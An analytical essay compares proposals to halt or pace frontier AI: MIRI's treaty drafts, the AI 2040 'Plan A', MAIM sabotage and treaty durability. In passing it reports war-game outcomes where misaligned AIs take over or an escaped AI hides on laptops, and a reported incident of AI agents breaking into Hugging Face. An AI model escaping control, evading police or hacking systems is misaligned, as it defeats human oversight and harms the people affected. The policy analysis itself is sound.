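Yudkowsky's North Korean example comes closest to a full scenario, with stolen chips, a warning, a refusal and an attack, but it leaves out most of the decisions that a government would have to make. He doesn't say how the United States and China learned about the data centre, how sure they were, or whether a copy of the model had already been moved elsewhere. He also doesn't say whether South Korea and Japan, which would be within range of any retaliation, had a say in the attack. On whether North Korea would fire its nuclear weapons, he says, "I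 don't think it would."

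## Holding the United States and China to the deal

The threat of a strike works best on a country with few chips and no way to replace them, which describes neither the United States nor China. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, China is building its own chip industry, and both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. In Yudkowsky's North Korean example they carry out the strike together, but if one of them broke the agreement, only the other could punish it.

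A great power could break the deal openly by throwing out the inspectors, which arms-control specialists call a breakout. It could then use every chip on its territory, while a hidden project would have only the chips that inspectors missed. Under the assumptions behind Scher and colleagues' timetable, 10 million H100-equivalents, about half the world's stock in 2026, could perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousand times the limit for a legal run, in just over a day.

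### What the halt texts rely on

MIRI's drafters rely on mutual inspection and shared fear. Inspections would probably reveal a breakout quickly, since expelling inspectors is itself a warning, but they wouldn't stop one. Scher and colleagues' agreement would let the offender veto any formal response, so the other power could only impose its own sanctions or attack a nuclear-armed rival.

Fear of extinction has to supply the remaining incentive to comply. A government convinced that any superintelligence would kill everyone has nothing to gain from building one, so it hardly needs deterring. But both governments have to be convinced, and each has to believe that the other is. Suppose American leaders thought superintelligence had a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, whoever built it. If they suspected that China had already started building it, keeping the agreement would no longer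 protect them from that risk, and racing would at least give them a chance of ending up in charge.

The country in the lead may also see the bargain differently from its rival. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay on the lessons of arms control, notes that a leading country expecting its advantage to last has little incentive to accept even limited monitoring.

No text about a halt depicts a great power breaking the agreement. Plan S ends before anyone cheats, and the treaty drafts can only list remedies. The closest example is the secret Chinese project in *AI 2040*, but it takes place under Plan A and depends on concealment. The detailed accounts of an open breach, or of cheating at a declared site, come from people who are not proposing a halt.

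### MAIM and the sabotage ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM in 2025, call a moratorium aspirational and not a viable plan. They argue that militaries want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would assume the other was continuing in secret.

*Superintelligence Strategy* bases Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on a prediction of what rivals would do anyway. If one state came close to building an AI that could dominate the world, its rivals would interfere, because they would be in danger whether or not that state kept control of the system. This gives MAIM a broader base than a shared fear of extinction would, because even a government that expects AI to be perfectly obedient has reason to stop a rival from owning it.

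The interference would start with spying on what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then tamper with its data or covertly spoil a training run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2009. If that failed, the state could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that the data centre needs, and then the building itself. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. To keep escalation under control, the three recommend that states announce their escalation ladders in advance, build data centres far from cities and let each other see what happens inside them.

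MIRI's drafts would benefit from such an escalation ladder. Article XII lists cyberattacks and bombing together, without saying that members should try cyberattacks first. The order matters a great deal against China or the United States, because a cyberattack that ruins a training run might not become public.

MAIM's weak point is the trigger for sabotage. Spies would have to recognise an unfinished bid for dominance among many legal projects that look similar. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical. Under MAIM alone, both countries keep building, and each has to guess when the other has gone too far. A halt would help because a FLOP limit and resident inspectors would give the rivals a definite limit to monitor.

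Nobody has written an account of a crisis under MAIM that is nearly as detailed as Plan A. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) makes this complaint about several rival proposals, including MAIM and Yudkowsky's TIME essay. He co-wrote *AI 2040*, so he has an interest in the comparison, but he is right that a plan's contradictions often appear only when somebody tries to write out how it would unfold.

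### Data centres in Mongolia and Canada

Kokotajlo's team wants the deal to be reversible. Under Plan A, companies keep building data centres through the 2030s while governments hold back better algorithms. If the deal then collapsed, the race would resume with far more chips than when the deal began. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in that case the world should return roughly to where it stood before the deal, which means destroying the data centres built since.

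The United States puts nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's sites are within easy reach of the rival's forces, which can destroy them without bombing the owner's homeland. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If China detected a breach, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American sites, and the United States could respond to a Chinese breach in the same way.

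Both countries also keep some chips in what the plan calls cold storage, where the other side cannot destroy them. These stocks match what each country had before the deal. Chip factories, and later the robots that could build more factories, go into special economic zones that the other side can attack.

The scheme doesn't address the political problems created by its choice of sites. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so American buildings there would be hard to defend, as intended. But Mongolia also sells most of its exports to China, and its government would be hosting buildings that China might one day bomb. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats both hosts as convenient locations rather than as sovereign countries with their own demands, and that making infrastructure vulnerable doesn't necessarily make a deal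 stable.

### Why a late breach is worse than an early one

The most detailed criticism of the scheme is *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry wood to study it. The fire represents a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster, and the wood represents the growing stock of chips.

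The calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own estimates. Compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to the start of 2033, or about 125-fold in total. It grows fivefold again over the next year and then roughly 1.6-fold a year until 2040, a further increase of about 80-fold. Forethought rounds both increases to 100-fold. Each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so after the first hundredfold increase, an explosion in 2033 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than in 2030. By 2040, compute would have grown 10,000-fold, making an explosion 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster than in 2030, which Forethought gives as about 600.

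The fivefold estimate matters a great deal, and *AI 2040* suggests a lower one. Its hidden project has 1/200 of the open projects' compute and progresses about 14 times more slowly. That is about a threefold difference in speed for each tenfold difference in compute, although leaked ideas also help the hidden project keep up. The table shows how long an explosion would take if it would have taken a year in 2030.

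| Speed-up from each tenfold increase in compute | If the deal fails in 2033 | If the deal fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 times (the AI Futures Project's estimate) | 15 days | 14 hours |

Even the top row would be frightening in 2040. The later growth rate is also uncertain, but even the lowest rate in the AI Futures Project's range makes the 2040 explosion about 240 times faster.

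Unused algorithms add to the danger. A government that broke the deal could speed up its AI development by immediately adopting all the published methods that the Consortium, the group of governments that runs Plan A, had judged too dangerous to use. More companies and countries would also have enough chips and knowledge to defect.

Forethought concludes that the pause would become unstable, because any country that feared a rival might reach superintelligence within a week would be tempted to go first. How much the extra speed matters depends on how great the risk would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster changes little. If the risk is 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, Plan A could make things much worse. People who favour a halt tend to hold something closer to the first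 view, so their greater worry is that the growing stock of chips makes a breach more tempting.

### Detecting the breach

On the fivefold estimate, a rival that took three days to notice an intelligence explosion in 2033 would still have about 12 days to act. By 2040, the same rival would be more than two days too late. Even a partial explosion could give the cheating government a head start in the race to rebuild, because it could copy its model weights and new algorithms elsewhere just before losing its data centres.

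Forethought expects a country preparing to cheat to attack the monitoring equipment first, possibly with millions of expert-level AIs searching for weaknesses. Forethought proposes that AI systems everywhere carry safeguards against such searches, but acknowledges that the people who maintain the equipment have to look for the same weaknesses.

The same percentage error in monitoring lets a country misuse more compute as its stock of chips grows. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Dean and Larsen, who both worked on *AI 2040*, examines how auditors could check what share of its compute a company spends on making AI more capable. It finds its basic method too weak for an enforced slowdown, but suggests that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even against determined cheating. Plan A's monitoring would be stricter than company audits. But if a similar error applied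 in 2033, when a country had 100 times its 2030 stock, it could misuse six times as much compute as it had owned when the deal began. On the fivefold estimate, that alone would make an explosion about 3.5 times faster.

How much error to accept is a political question. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections gave both sides opportunities to spy. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert, as War on the Rocks recounts. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Under Plan A, the United States and China would also have to decide how much doubt to accept, but with most of their new industry at stake.

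### Destroying the chips in time

A government planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt the rival's armed forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests banning each power's military from its own data centres and from anywhere near the host country. The ban would help in Mongolia, where American troops would be conspicuous, but it would be harder to arrange for China's sites in Canada, an American ally that could not stay neutral in the same way.

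A third power complicates the arrangement further. If Europe caught up with the leaders, it might have some data centres near the United States and others near China. The United States could then destroy only part of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe might instead cooperate on an intelligence explosion that the United States couldn't stop. Kokotajlo's team hopes that many countries will reach the frontier, because that spreads power, but this would also weaken the plan's deterrent.

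### Choosing to do it

Forethought is most concerned that a government able to destroy its rival's data centres would decide not to. In nuclear deterrence, neither the United States nor Russia attacks because the other would attack in return. Plan A depends on China attacking American data centres if the United States starts a secret intelligence explosion, even though China knows that the United States would then destroy its data centres too. The fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear attacks would therefore protect the country that broke the deal.

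Responding to a broken AI deal also differs from nuclear retaliation because the government has not been attacked and still has its whole economy to lose. A country that has just suffered a nuclear attack has little left to save by holding back.

Destroying the data centres would not be enough, because the factories could soon replace them and the robots could soon rebuild the factories. By the late 2030s the full threat therefore covers most of the physical economy of both countries. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against a decision like this one.

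The balance of compute makes the choice harder for China. Forethought takes the following shares for 2040 from the plan.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the deal holds | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Cold storage only, after mutual destruction | 80% | 8% | 12% |

China has more than half as much compute as the United States while the deal holds, but would have only a tenth as much afterwards. A Chinese leader who punished an American breach would therefore put China further behind in any race that followed. The destruction would still slow that race, since cold storage holds only as much compute as the world had before the deal, and a leader who feared a loss of control might accept a weaker position to gain time.

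The United States would have the opposite incentives. Mutual destruction would restore its ten-to-one lead, so an American president could have a reason to call a doubtful case a breach. Chinese leaders would know this when deciding whether to put their data centres in Canada.

The scheme might still deter cheating. A leader tempted to cheat can't be sure that the rival will hold back, and even a one-in-four chance of losing most of the economy might be too great a risk. Nuclear deterrence also depends partly on threats that would be senseless to carry out. But cheating offers a much larger gain here, and the cheater needs the rival to hesitate for only a few days.

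As a fix, Forethought proposes letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a breach, without asking a human. This would make the threat believable, but a false alarm would be catastrophic. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. An automatic system would have no human to make that judgement. The proposal would also require governments to trust AI with a decision this large at a time when the whole plan assumes they can't yet trust AI.

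The "continue" messages seem more promising than the bombs. China could withhold them from a tenth of the American chips for a day, see how Washington reacted and then resume. Withholding them by mistake would waste some work rather than ruin an industry, so a government could act on weaker evidence. This works only if the chips' owner can't disable the switch, and the owner would have years to study it.

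### A missile launch without radar

The critic who called Plan A's missing procedures a recurring Cuban Missile Crisis also questioned the trigger for destruction. In a comment under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic noted that both sides know radar in Siberia, Greenland and Canada would show a missile attack. Nuclear deterrence would work much less well if the only sign of a launch were a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that missiles had been launched, or might have been. The critic thinks an AI deal would be in that position.

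A vague trigger is also easier to misuse. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States, it might gain from destroying everyone's chips and falsely claim to have seen a breach. Chinese leaders might worry that an unstable American president would destroy the chips for no good reason. The critic's example suggests that one government would gain from a false accusation, while the cold-storage shares suggest that the other would. Either could be true at different times, so each side has reason to distrust the other's evidence.

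### What remains when compute stops growing

Forethought's alternative to Plan A is to freeze the chip supply and let algorithms improve slowly. That would leave far less computing power to fuel rapid AI progress if the deal collapsed. But new algorithms leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do, and AI that improves through better algorithms may be harder to understand than AI that improves through size. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall, but leans towards starting with its alternative, partly because governments could add chips later, whereas nobody would want to demolish chips and factories already built.

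A full halt freezes both, so most of the calculation above no longer applies. A breakout after ten years would start with roughly the same number of chips as one on the first day, and with few new algorithms if the research ban had held. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would still take about a year. If governments let the stock shrink to a tenth as chips wore out, it would take about five years on the same fivefold estimate. This would be much less reassuring to those who expect today's chips to be enough for an explosion lasting a month.

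A breach would also be easier to recognise, because any large training run would be illegal. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) expects that owners would have to close their data centres until the verification tools were ready, which could make the evidence clearer still. If a data centre that was supposed to be closed drew 100 megawatts, that would be fairly good evidence of a breach.

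Punishment would also do less damage, because the economy would not depend on billions of robots. Losing the data centres would hurt banks, hospitals and software companies, as the attacks on Amazon's sites did on a small scale, but it would not destroy most of a country's industry.

The location of the chips would be a greater problem in a halt than under Plan A. Plan A can put data centres in Mongolia and Canada because nearly all of its compute is built after the deal. In a halt, nearly all of the compute would already exist, and MIRI's draft would leave large data centres where they are. To destroy each other's data centres, China would have to bomb Virginia and the United States would have to bomb Inner Mongolia. Plan A puts the chips built before the deal in cold storage and doesn't rely on a threat to bomb them.

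Governments could move the chips abroad, fit them with switches, or destroy many of them, as the commenter who wanted a stricter Plan S proposed. Switches controlled by Scher and colleagues' Council would not be enough, because either power could veto an order to turn off its own chips. Plan A's "continue" messages avoid this, because the chips stop unless the rival keeps approving their use. The same rule in MIRI's agreement would let either power shut down the other's chips without a vote. The other would do the same, but during a halt both would lose only the use of today's AI.

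## Whether states would sign and how long the halt would last

Nearly all the enforcement described so far depends on the United States and China agreeing to it first. Nobody who proposes a halt claims that the two governments are ready to agree. Proponents disagree about what would change the governments' minds, and critics doubt that a deal would last the decades a halt might need.

### How the writers get from today to a signature

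Yudkowsky's TIME essay lists what governments should do. The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is offered to governments that have "recognized the dangers". Neither text describes how a government would come to recognise those dangers.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. They therefore propose that governments begin with transparency and other confidence-building measures, which require little sacrifice, and take more demanding steps as support grows. They note that arms control has usually developed in stages. They also hope to win over people who don't fear misaligned AI, because a halt would also hold back mass unemployment, misuse and instability between states.

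This staged path is hard to reconcile with their argument against pausing later. They say governments have to stop before anyone trains a system that could do great harm just by running, because nobody can predict when AI will become dangerous. Every year of delay also spreads chips more widely. But moving in stages takes time. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting strategic nuclear arms in 1969 and didn't sign a treaty that cut them until 1991.

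In *AI 2040*, frightening events lead to a deal. The American government goes through several "Mythos moments", named after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, and concludes that it can't control AI while the race continues. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes public demand in the story as growing with each shock and with anxiety about jobs. The two governments then rush through a crude stopgap deal and improve it later.

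According to Astral Codex Ten, the story assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when it has reason to. It can therefore help show whether China would accept a good offer, but not whether Washington would make one. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he has no strong opinion about which country is less likely to want a deal, but would probably say the United States, because it is ahead.

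His team's war games give some idea of what happens without the stipulation. In most of the roughly 100 games, the scenario began a few months before AI could automate AI research, and players did what they thought their government or company would do. Most games ended without a shutdown. In a fair number, the American and Chinese players agreed to one, but usually too late, after an AI had gone rogue.

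In about four games, an international body had closed most data centres and was planning a slower restart, while the United States or China ran a small secret project on smuggled chips. In these games, an escaped AI was also moving from laptop to laptop to avoid the police. The players ran out of time before learning how it would end.

The games are weak evidence of how often real governments would act, because the players aren't presidents and the people running the games believe in the danger. But they do show a problem with waiting for a warning, since an event bad enough to persuade a president may do damage that a halt can no longer repair.

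Kokotajlo takes comfort from how quickly governments change their minds. The Trump administration had treated AI licensing as a terrible idea, he says, and then ordered a halt to Claude's deployment because users might get around its safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies within months of Hitler's invasion in 1941, but they kept spying on each other, and their common enemy was visible and had already attacked.

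Plan A's authors don't expect it to happen. The 80,000 Hours summary puts their estimate for Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%, while Friedman reports that individual authors put Plan A at 3–15%. The looser wording may explain the difference. Lawfare mentions that Kokotajlo has changed his estimate since publication. Friedman adds that the authors' analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply a 2–10% chance that the two powers sign such a deal and keep it in good order for a decade.

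### What the United States would give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would mean giving up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They say it would also create some risk of authoritarian abuse and cede the American lead in AI.

The last drawback is smaller than it sounds, because American companies could keep running the models they trained before the halt, and the FLOP limits would stop Chinese companies from training equally capable ones. Washington would still lose the chance to turn its lead into superintelligence. Under Plan A, the United States keeps its lead in compute but gives up its lead in algorithms, because companies have to publish them. In this respect, a halt might therefore suit Washington better than Plan A would, and suit Beijing worse.

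It is easier to win support for Plan A than for a halt because Plan A promises more economic growth. In Kokotajlo's scenario the economy eventually doubles every year, and he told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". The main benefit of a halt is avoiding a disaster, though Kokotajlo thinks that AI frozen at its 2026 level would still transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

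For Americans who don't fear losing control of AI, he offers two other reasons to sign. A race to superintelligence could start a world war, because other countries would see that they were about to lose everything. It could also let one person or company take over the country. He admits that the president and the heads of the AI companies are the hardest to persuade with this second reason, since they might be tempted to race and end up in charge themselves. He thinks they should still worry about losing that struggle. But the argument has a serious gap if it doesn't persuade the president, because only the president can make the deal.

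The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that domestic politics may drive AI policy more than rivalry does, and Kokotajlo now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to follow. He suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which he thinks now take up perhaps half. He guesses this would slow progress by 25% to 50%.

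He doesn't think China would gain much, because it copies so much from American companies that slowing them would slow China too. Scher and colleagues expect China to catch up within about six months if the United States stopped alone. Both could be right, since a Chinese company can catch up by copying and then have nothing left to copy. So a modest American limit is a reasonable first step, but the American lead is too short for a one-sided halt.

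### Why China might sign, and why it might not

In the story, Chinese leaders have the same worries as American ones. China is also behind in the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position, and the published research would help its companies catch up.

Kokotajlo doubts that Chinese leaders see it this way today. He thinks they probably don't take loss of control seriously and probably believe time is on their side. As long as both are true, he doesn't expect them to want a deal. Incidents like the Hugging Face hack might frighten them. They might also realise that America's advantage in compute will keep it ahead, and that superintelligence is too close for a strategy that takes decades.

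The same doubt came up under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, where one author acknowledged that China might catch up, or might not realise what a lead of a few months could mean. Either would remove the main reason for wanting a tie. Plan A therefore needs China to be behind and to know it, and the United States to be ahead but frightened enough to stop.

Persuading China to accept a halt would take different arguments than Plan A would, because a halt would keep China's models weaker than America's for as long as it lasted and wouldn't provide the published research that makes Plan A attractive. Chinese leaders who feared extinction might accept those terms. Leaders who feared only losing the race might also accept, since staying permanently in second place would be better than facing an American superintelligence, but they would ask for more in return.

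Chip smuggling could spoil a deal that both governments wanted. If Beijing doesn't know where some of the chips are, it can't prove that they aren't in a secret project, and Washington would have no reason to believe its denials. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

### Friedman's objection: a deal can be checkable and still unacceptable

Friedman thinks that *AI 2040* confuses a shared interest with a bargain that both sides would accept. The United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits, who inspects military sites and who profits after a slowdown. Washington would most resist the parts of Plan A that attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, China would see it as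 containment. Inspections can show whether a country is complying, but they don't give it a reason to continue.

He also rejects the idea that China will agree once it understands the stakes. Its leaders might understand them perfectly and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to better AI under an international consortium that could expose secrets, constrain the army and reduce the Party's power. He finds the assumptions about the United States unrealistic too. A president can't simply command private laboratories, because Congress passes the laws and controls spending and courts protect property, and treaties need the Senate's consent.

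Kokotajlo responds to the problem of relative power by saying that negotiators can trade. If the plan gives China too much, the United States can ask for more compute or another concession. He has no strong opinion about the final terms. His response shows that a bargain might exist, but Friedman wants a reason to think that one does.

The objection is weaker against a halt, because nobody would have to agree on how to share algorithms or trillions of dollars of new wealth, or decide which new models are safe. A halt would still lock in the current ranking, and MIRI's agreement would still let foreign inspectors into data centres that do military work. Scher and colleagues rely on fear of extinction to outweigh these concerns, but Friedman argues that a common danger doesn't determine who comes out ahead.

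His alternative starts small, with crisis hotlines, notifications, shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities, and limited access to declared civilian data centres. He would also ease some export controls in return for cooperation. These steps resemble MIRI's first stage, but MIRI wants its stages to end in a halt, while he sees Plan A as a possible endpoint in the distant future.

### The diplomacy of 2026

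Some events of 2026 fit the early part of these paths. Leaders and staff of AI companies called for the industry to pace its development. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But President Trump refused to slow AI down.

The dialogue is the kind of first step that MIRI and Friedman both recommend, but it commits neither government to a limit. The accord is a weak version of Kokotajlo's domestic regulation, since a company can abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor pulls ahead. The warning that Kokotajlo hoped would change minds had already come in July, when the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. It helped persuade some people building AI, but not the person who would have to sign a treaty.

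In *AI 2040*, the president who makes the deal is elected in 2028, so Trump's refusal doesn't contradict the scenario. But his refusal leaves little time for MIRI's stages if AI companies automate their own research around 2028, as Kokotajlo expects.

### How long such agreements last

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect on February 5, 2011. It was to run for ten years, with an option of five more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The two countries used the option, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Vladimir Putin had proposed keeping to its limits for another year, but Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026).

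The other agreements that UIAMP's *The Potential Extension of New START* and Astral Codex Ten mention ended differently.

| Agreement | In effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| Open Skies Treaty | 2002–2020 | The United States withdrew, though others stayed |
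| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | The United States withdrew, and Iran later exceeded the limits |
| New START | 2011–2026 | It expired |

In all four withdrawals, a president abandoned an agreement that an earlier president had signed. The Senate had approved the first three agreements, so its consent would not be enough to make a halt last.

A third country can also undo a deal between two. *Post New START* (2026), a presentation from Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that the Trump administration considers agreements with Russia alone "obsolete" because China is building up its nuclear forces. If India or a group of European countries built up AI chips during a halt, an American president could call an agreement with China obsolete for the same reason.

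Some agreements have lasted much longer. In his 2025 talk, Scher cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, all of which remain in force after decades. He warned against assuming that a ban on superintelligence would therefore be routine. A treaty can also last without working as intended. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to the convention banning such weapons. The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because companies could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals. Governments have no substitute for superintelligence that would give them the same power.

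The AI Futures Project expects a shutdown to end too. In Axios's summary, the project thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. If the 48% risk of failure over ten years were spread evenly, it would be about 6% a year, and a deal would have a 14% chance of lasting 30 years, roughly the time Yudkowsky thought safe AI might need. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be about 2.3%. That is possible, since two of the treaties in the table lasted 30 years. But the 48% estimate is for Plan A, and Kokotajlo guesses that a complete shutdown would be less stable.

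### What the time would be for

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need to have spent several years successfully solving problems in their field, and experts would have to agree that the methods work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to resume development. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough.

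Kokotajlo would shorten the wait by having trustworthy human-level AIs work on alignment. He thinks a billion of them, working at a hundred times human speed, might solve it in a few years, while humans alone probably couldn't do it in a decade. Nobody would be allowed to build those AIs during a halt, so the work would take longer and the deal would be more likely to fail before alignment is solved. Scher and colleagues reply that the first human-level AIs may be neither trustworthy nor controllable, and that relying on them would be reckless.

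This disagreement largely explains why some prefer a halt and others prefer Plan A. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, even if governments carry it out, and compares the plan to Russian roulette. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance unacceptable. Kokotajlo accepts the higher risk because he doesn't believe a halt would last.

Alexander also argues against waiting too long because nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failing political systems threaten people too, and he thinks AI could help with all of them. Delay reduces the risk from AI, but these other risks add up, so at some point waiting longer would do more harm than good. He thinks that point is decades rather than centuries away.

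One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed using a long halt to make people more intelligent, so that wiser generations could decide what to do about AI. A co-author of the scenario replied that raising everyone's IQ by 45 points, as the commenter imagined, would take at least 40 years even if everything went quickly. He added that many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are very clever.

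### What happens when a halt ends

One recent war game depicted something close to the end of a halt. The players tried a cruder version of Plan A, which limited how much compute companies could use for AI development but didn't show outsiders what they did with it. Because inspectors knew so little, they kept cutting the limit. Few people could work with the AIs, and alignment research made little progress. After a couple of years, a new American administration lifted the restrictions. Companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this has happened in about two games.

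A halt under MIRI's draft could end the same way, because the companies would still have their chips.

Nuclear treaties suggest that countries can rearm faster after a deal ends if it let them keep weapons in storage. New START limited the weapons the United States and Russia could deploy but let them store others. Knox's *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates that without limits the two countries could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy theirs. After it ended in 2019, the US Army took almost five years to deploy a new intermediate-range launcher abroad, even though the launcher could fire an existing naval missile.

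### Dismantling the chip industry

The commenter who wanted a stricter Plan S drew a similar conclusion about chips. In that version, governments would destroy chips, factories, extreme-ultraviolet machines and the equipment for building those machines. They would also disperse the engineers so that the companies lost their know-how. If the deal then failed, the commenter expects countries to need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again. Diplomats could use that time to revive the deal.

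The proposal would make a breach much slower and easier to see, as Scher and colleagues accept. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they decided against the proposal because they wanted to keep today's AI in use and thought governments would more readily sign a milder agreement. They are optimistic that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would stop "rogue states" even with the chips in place. That may be true for a small country, but it doesn't address the worry about an American or Chinese breakout, where the extra years would help most.

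The commenter thought the damage outside the AI industry would be limited. One *AI 2040* author, imagining the world of 2040 after such a deal, supposed that people had "learned to live without computers". That is probably too bleak, since existing computers would keep working for years. But the factories that make the best AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops. Older factories would have to close too, since Huawei's AI chips come from Chinese plants that have no extreme-ultraviolet machines. The equipment in those plants can also make chips for many ordinary products, so a thorough dismantling would affect much more than AI.

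The commenter also guessed that dismantling the industry would cause a stock market crash no more than twice as large as the one Plan A would cause, because investors lose the expected AI boom either way. Another participant objected that a delay of a hundred years is far worse for investors than a delay of ten. At an interest rate of 2.5%, for example, a ten-year delay reduces the present value of a fortune by about 22%, and a hundred-year delay reduces it by about 92%.

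The commenter granted this, but pointed out that Plan A also begins with a complete stop, and that investors wouldn't know whether governments would ever lift it. The commenter now guessed that Plan A's crash would be 30% to 50% as large as the one from dismantling. The other participant thought even the 30% estimate was based on about double the right probability that governments would later destroy the chips. On these guesses, dismantling would cause a crash two to about seven times as large as Plan A's.

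Much of the loss would fall on countries that didn't negotiate the deal. Taiwan would have to give up its most important industry, and the Netherlands and South Korea would lose some of their largest companies. Friedman complains that *AI 2040* calls worldwide participation "surprisingly easy" and treats such countries as side issues, when each has its own interests and bargaining power. That complaint applies much more strongly to a plan that would blow up these countries' factories.

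China might also rebuild sooner than the United States, because it has spent years learning to make chips without the best foreign machines, while the United States depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch equipment. An American president would want an estimate of the difference before agreeing to destroy anything.

One *AI 2040* author called the proposal "net positive" but doubted that it was better than Plan A, because the world would face the same problem when development resumed if nobody had used the pause to do useful work with advanced AI. The commenter replied that the world might improve in the meantime. The commenter would feel much better about starting again if the world made as much progress towards democracy and peace in the next hundred years as Europe has made since 1926, a period that includes the Second World War, and if the United States and China became as friendly as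 France and Germany are now.
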